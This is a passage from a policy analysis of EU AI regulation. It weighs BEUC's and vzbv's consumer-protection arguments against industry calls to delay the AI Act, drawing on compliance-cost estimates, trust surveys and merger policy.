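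If an employee really weighs the score against other information, the GDPR's right no longer protects the applicant. The AI Act's right would, as vzbv pointed out, because it applies even when a person is involved in the decision. For car loans, though, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap. Since 20 November 2026, governments have had to ensure that lenders who use automated processing to assess applicants explain and review the assessment on request. The directive does not cover mortgages or job applications.

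So the delay harms this applicant less than BEUC's general warnings suggest. She mainly loses the check on the software before the bank uses it. She may learn from an explanation that her address lowered her score, but not whether the software treats everyone from her neighbourhood unfairly. If she suspects discrimination and wants compensation, she depends on national law, because the Commission has withdrawn the directive that might have helped her.

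### Personal data and the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Omnibus could weaken her position further. In it, the Commission proposed allowing fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made them. Insurers had asked for looser rules on such decisions, provided that safeguards remained.

BEUC's main concern is the use of personal data to train AI. The Commission wants to let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" for this, a legal basis in the GDPR that does not require consent. BEUC argues that this would favour companies that already hold large amounts of data and make it harder for people to challenge how their data is used. DIGITALEUROPE says it only wants to clarify existing law. This claim has some merit, because *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest. But the practice is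 legally disputed, and the new rule would settle the dispute largely in the companies' favour.

The national governments backed the change on 21 October 2026. The privacy group noyb called their decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments sided with the critics on another point and kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue cannot begin before then.

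Meanwhile the Commission is proposing stricter consumer law. On 11 November 2026 it published the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban manipulative designs, make subscriptions easier to cancel and let consumers turn off addictive features that encourage overspending. Depending on the final wording, it might also cover companion apps like Replika, which the AI Act barely regulates. A parallel proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover and require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

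BEUC supports the Digital Fairness Act. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (BEUC, 2026) argues that the AI Act covers only specific problems and that general consumer law has to be the "safety net" for the rest. DIGITALEUROPE had argued in February that existing law already covers many of the practices concerned. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

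## Whether consumer protection and trust depend on European AI firms

BEUC does not appear to have set out in any one paper the full argument that Europe can protect consumers without AI champions of its own. Readers have to piece it together from papers on AI, data protection and mergers, most of which BEUC wrote in response to specific proposals. Most of the argument about trust comes from vzbv.

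These papers mix the claim that the EU can protect consumers whether or not Europe has a company that builds frontier models with the more ambitious claim that strict rules help European companies. BEUC made the second claim in its December 2025 letter, when it told national governments that removing the rules "would undermine, not enable European digital sovereignty". BEUC needs only the first claim to oppose a delay. The second might win over politicians who care more about growth, but it needs much more evidence.

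### A harm is the same whoever causes it

BEUC wants a company's duties to depend more on the risk of its AI system than on the company's size. A woman denied a car loan because of faulty credit-scoring software is no better off if the developer is small or European. In its October 2025 paper, vzbv wrote that the size of the company behind an AI system is "irrelevant to the risk it poses to consumers".

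The provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. Much of the cost of setting one up is the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so the small company pays far more per customer to prevent what may be the same harm to each.

DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 estimate of well over €300,000 was for a company with 50 employees putting one AI product on the market. It took the figure from a study by the think tank CEPS and two partners for the Commission. CEPS explained its numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

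CEPS said that a company that already has such a system pays less and that only providers of high-risk AI need one, but DIGITALEUROPE's letter left out both conditions. CEPS was correcting another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which had used the same study to claim a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business. The correction also applies to DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €300,000, which is near the top of the range for a company starting from scratch. Much of that cost would not recur with the next product.

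Commission staff left quality management systems out of their cost assessment. They said that most companies making AI already had them and that counting them would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's study, replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk. The staff's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a young software company is much less likely to have a quality management system.

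DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (March 2026) gave higher figures of up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, or €600,000 at the start with certification and staff included. DIGITALEUROPE said this would cut small companies' profits by 30–40%. It took the €600,000 from a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. The €600,000 includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, about €100,000 a year for compliance staff and 10–20% of managers' time. Makers of credit-scoring software can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they would avoid the cost of outside certification, the largest of these extra costs.

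Other estimates vary widely. Small companies expected to pay up to €200,000 a year, according to Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025). The European AI Forum, an association that lobbies for AI start-ups, wrote in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that preparing a high-risk system could cost "tens of thousands of euros". All these figures are forecasts, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the Act would not affect most small companies, according to the Irish government's *AI Act – SME Test*.

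For a company that wants to build frontier models, compliance is a much smaller part of the budget. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strict rules that Parliament then wanted for foundation models, assuming San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. Compliance came to about €820,000, or 1.34% of the total investment, for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for a model a hundred times larger. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope", and it did not count the cost of a delayed launch. But even if compliance cost ten times as much, it would be under 1% of the investment in the larger model.

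The cost estimates are therefore a reason to help small makers of high-risk products, for example with simpler paperwork or public money, but not to treat European companies differently from foreign ones.

### Trust comes from enforceable rules

vzbv has the clearest version of the argument about trust. In *Simplifying EU Digital Legislation* (2025), its executive director, Ramona Pop, said that consumers' trust was essential for the acceptance of AI and so "the foundation for innovation and stable markets". vzbv had written a month earlier that weaker protection "predictably depresses adoption" of digital services. Many politicians accept at least the general idea. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) describe consumer protection and competitiveness as "mutually reinforcing".

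The most recent evidence is a survey that vzbv published in February 2026. The research company eye square questioned 1,000 internet users aged 16 and over in October 2025, with a margin of error of up to three percentage points. Of these, 63% said they trusted companies' handling of their data more if the GDPR covered those companies. And 87% said that being able to trust a company with their data was very or rather important when they decided whether to use its services.

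The survey measured stated views on data protection rather than behaviour or attitudes to AI. Someone who calls trust very important may still use a chatbot they distrust because it is free and saves them an hour. The older surveys that vzbv cites have the same weakness. In a 2023 EU survey, 70% of consumers were concerned about how companies used and shared their data, and 38% said their trust in online shopping had fallen as a result. A 2025 survey by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, comes closer to measuring behaviour, since more than a third of respondents said they were reluctant to use digital services. But it does not show that stricter rules would make them less reluctant.

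ChatGPT does not fit easily with the theory that regulation makes people use AI more, because it gained a mass audience in Europe before the AI Act became law. The German consumer group vzbv could reply that the first users of a technology are the least cautious, or that people will hold back when their health or money is at stake. Researchers could test this by comparing how people use AI before and after the Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. The evidence so far shows that people want rules, but it does not establish that rules increase their use of AI.

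Even if the rules increase trust, European companies may not benefit more than others. The Act also covers American chatbots sold in Europe, so consumers would have the same reason to trust those. A European company would have an advantage only if it complied more cheaply than its competitors, or if customers could see that it complied better. vzbv says that many European companies already do well with products such as privacy-friendly AI, but it names only two, Brighter AI and Sordi.ai.

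Consumer groups don't really need to argue that rules increase the use of AI products, because some good rules reduce it. If a companion app had to explain how it uses affection to sell extras, some users might leave, and they would probably be better off.

### Delay mainly helps dominant foreign companies

BEUC argues that non-European companies would gain most from the Commission's proposals. This is plausible for the personal data proposals, but less so for the delay of the high-risk duties, because a German start-up making recruitment software gets the same sixteen extra months as its American competitor.

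European start-ups had also asked for a delay. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), close to 30 founders, executives and investors signed a letter in June 2025 calling for a pause in the Act's rollout. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. The signatories included people from the AI companies Lovable, Legora and Synthesia. A few days later, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, backed the chief executives' call for a two-year pause, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). In October, the European AI Forum asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months.

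Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, told Sifted that large companies would probably cope because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff, but that the result would be less innovation and more concentration. BEUC also fears concentration but draws the opposite conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with its own policy on small companies. It accepts lighter duties for genuinely small firms, which makes sense mainly if the full duties burden them more than larger firms. If they do, small firms also gain more from a delay, relative to their size.

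BEUC answers this well by proposing that relief go only to those who need it. Simpler paperwork for a start-up reduces its disadvantage against Google, while a general delay also lets Google wait. In April 2026 BEUC wanted to limit simplified quality management for high-risk AI to small firms without "partner or linked enterprises", meaning firms that no other company controls or owns a large part of. This would stop a large group from claiming relief through a small subsidiary. BEUC's German member, vzbv, went further and opposed any weaker rules for small firms.

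The German AI Association (2026), which lobbies for AI companies, defended relief for mid-caps by arguing that a single funding round or burst of hiring can push a start-up over the size limit before it has had time to prepare for compliance. BEUC's paper did not address this argument. A transition period might solve the problem without giving every mid-cap permanent relief. The association also complained that large customers use contracts to push their own duties onto small suppliers, a problem that calls for better rules rather than a delay.

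Not all small companies want lighter rules, either. In November 2023 the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 members, supported regulating foundation models, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). This is understandable, since a small company that builds on someone else's model benefits if the maker has to fix the model's faults. BEUC also pointed out that the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, opposed the 2025 proposal for a delay. These companies, however, expect to earn money from the Act.

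### Competition makes companies competitive

BEUC has written about European champions mainly in the context of mergers. It responded to Draghi's report on the day it came out, 9 September 2024, in *Draghi push for competitiveness must not come at expense of competition* (2024). BEUC welcomed his plans for cheaper energy and for an EU-wide capital market, which could increase investment in innovation. It objected to his support for consolidation and deregulation in sectors such as telecoms, which it expected to raise prices. Reyna said giving big companies more power did not make businesses more competitive globally.

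In its March 2026 checklist, *Strengthening EU merger control*, BEUC warned against weakening merger rules "in the name of European Champions". Its main example was again telecoms. Spain and Portugal, where more operators compete, have better fibre coverage than Belgium and Germany. That fits BEUC's argument, but a comparison of four countries cannot rule out other causes, such as the state of the old network or the cost of digging up streets.

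BEUC's longer paper, *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), responded to draft guidelines the Commission published in April. It added evidence from airlines, where passengers paid on average 11% more in the two years after Air Berlin left the market than they had before. It also quoted a 2025 OECD review, which found that the savings companies promise from mergers are often small or short-lived, or never appear. BEUC wanted companies to grow through a more complete single market and easier access to capital rather than through mergers.

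Silicon Continent, a blog otherwise critical of the EU's record on innovation, also supports this view. Its post *What Draghi gets wrong* argues that large companies often use their size to collect profits and influence regulators instead of innovating. It too uses telecoms as its example, noting that a mobile contract costs about €15 a month in Europe and €43 in the United States. But the post also cites 2005 research by Aghion and colleagues, which found that innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition. If that is right, adding competitors does not always increase innovation.

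Telecoms and airline mergers are a poor guide to mergers in frontier AI. When two of a country's three mobile operators merge, customers lose one of the few companies they could switch to. Europe's makers of frontier models are small challengers in a market that American companies lead, so a merger between two of them would take away little choice. EU merger policy already presumes that many mergers are harmless if the companies' combined market share is below 25%.

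Frontier AI also needs far more capital than most start-ups can raise. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that building GPT-4 had required about €457 million, and that a model trained with nearly five times as much computing power would require almost €2 billion. Europe could end up with ten competing companies, none of which could afford such a model. Merging them would not necessarily help, because the merged company would still need investors. BEUC's evidence therefore offers little guidance on how to create a frontier AI company, although the deeper capital markets it supports would probably help.

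BEUC's most relevant point for AI is about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a start-up to remove a future competitor. The draft guidelines contain an "innovation shield", under which the Commission would presume that certain purchases of start-ups are harmless. BEUC wants to deny this protection to the largest companies in a market and to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the EU's Digital Markets Act regulates. This might stop an American company from buying a promising European AI firm, but it might also discourage investors who fund start-ups in the hope of selling them to such a buyer.

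### Dependence on foreign companies

BEUC's case depends on foreign companies continuing to sell in Europe. The AI Act can make their products safer but cannot force companies to offer them. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, its licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. Europeans could still use finished products that contained these models, so the restriction mainly hurt European developers. Meta had blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with European regulators was mainly about using personal data for training, which postponing the AI Act would not have settled.

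Foreign governments can also press the EU to change its rules. In July 2025 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported that the US government and American technology companies had lobbied to delay the AI Act. The Commission proposed a delay four months later. European companies had also asked for one, so it is unclear how much the American pressure mattered.

The German AI Association argues that regulation alone cannot secure European sovereignty and that Europe needs "competitive, scaling European AI companies". This is the best reason for wanting champions, because if European products could replace American ones, the EU could enforce its rules with less fear of losing access. Competition among foreign suppliers also provides some of this security, since customers can switch if one company leaves. But it helps less against the US government, which can apply pressure on behalf of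 all American companies at once.

A European champion could also make the EU less willing to enforce its rules, because a government may find it harder to refuse a domestic company than a foreign one. Mistral lobbied against strict duties for foundation models in 2023 and asked for a delay in 2025.

Even if Europe needs champions, delaying consumer protection would be justified only if the rules were a main reason Europe has none. For frontier models, the cost estimates suggest that raising capital is a much bigger problem than compliance. vzbv blames Europe's weak competitiveness on too little investment, a shortage of skilled workers, slow broadband expansion and poorly digitised public services. Small makers of high-risk products, such as start-ups that sell recruitment software, have a better case for relief from the rules, but they are not going to replace OpenAI or Google.
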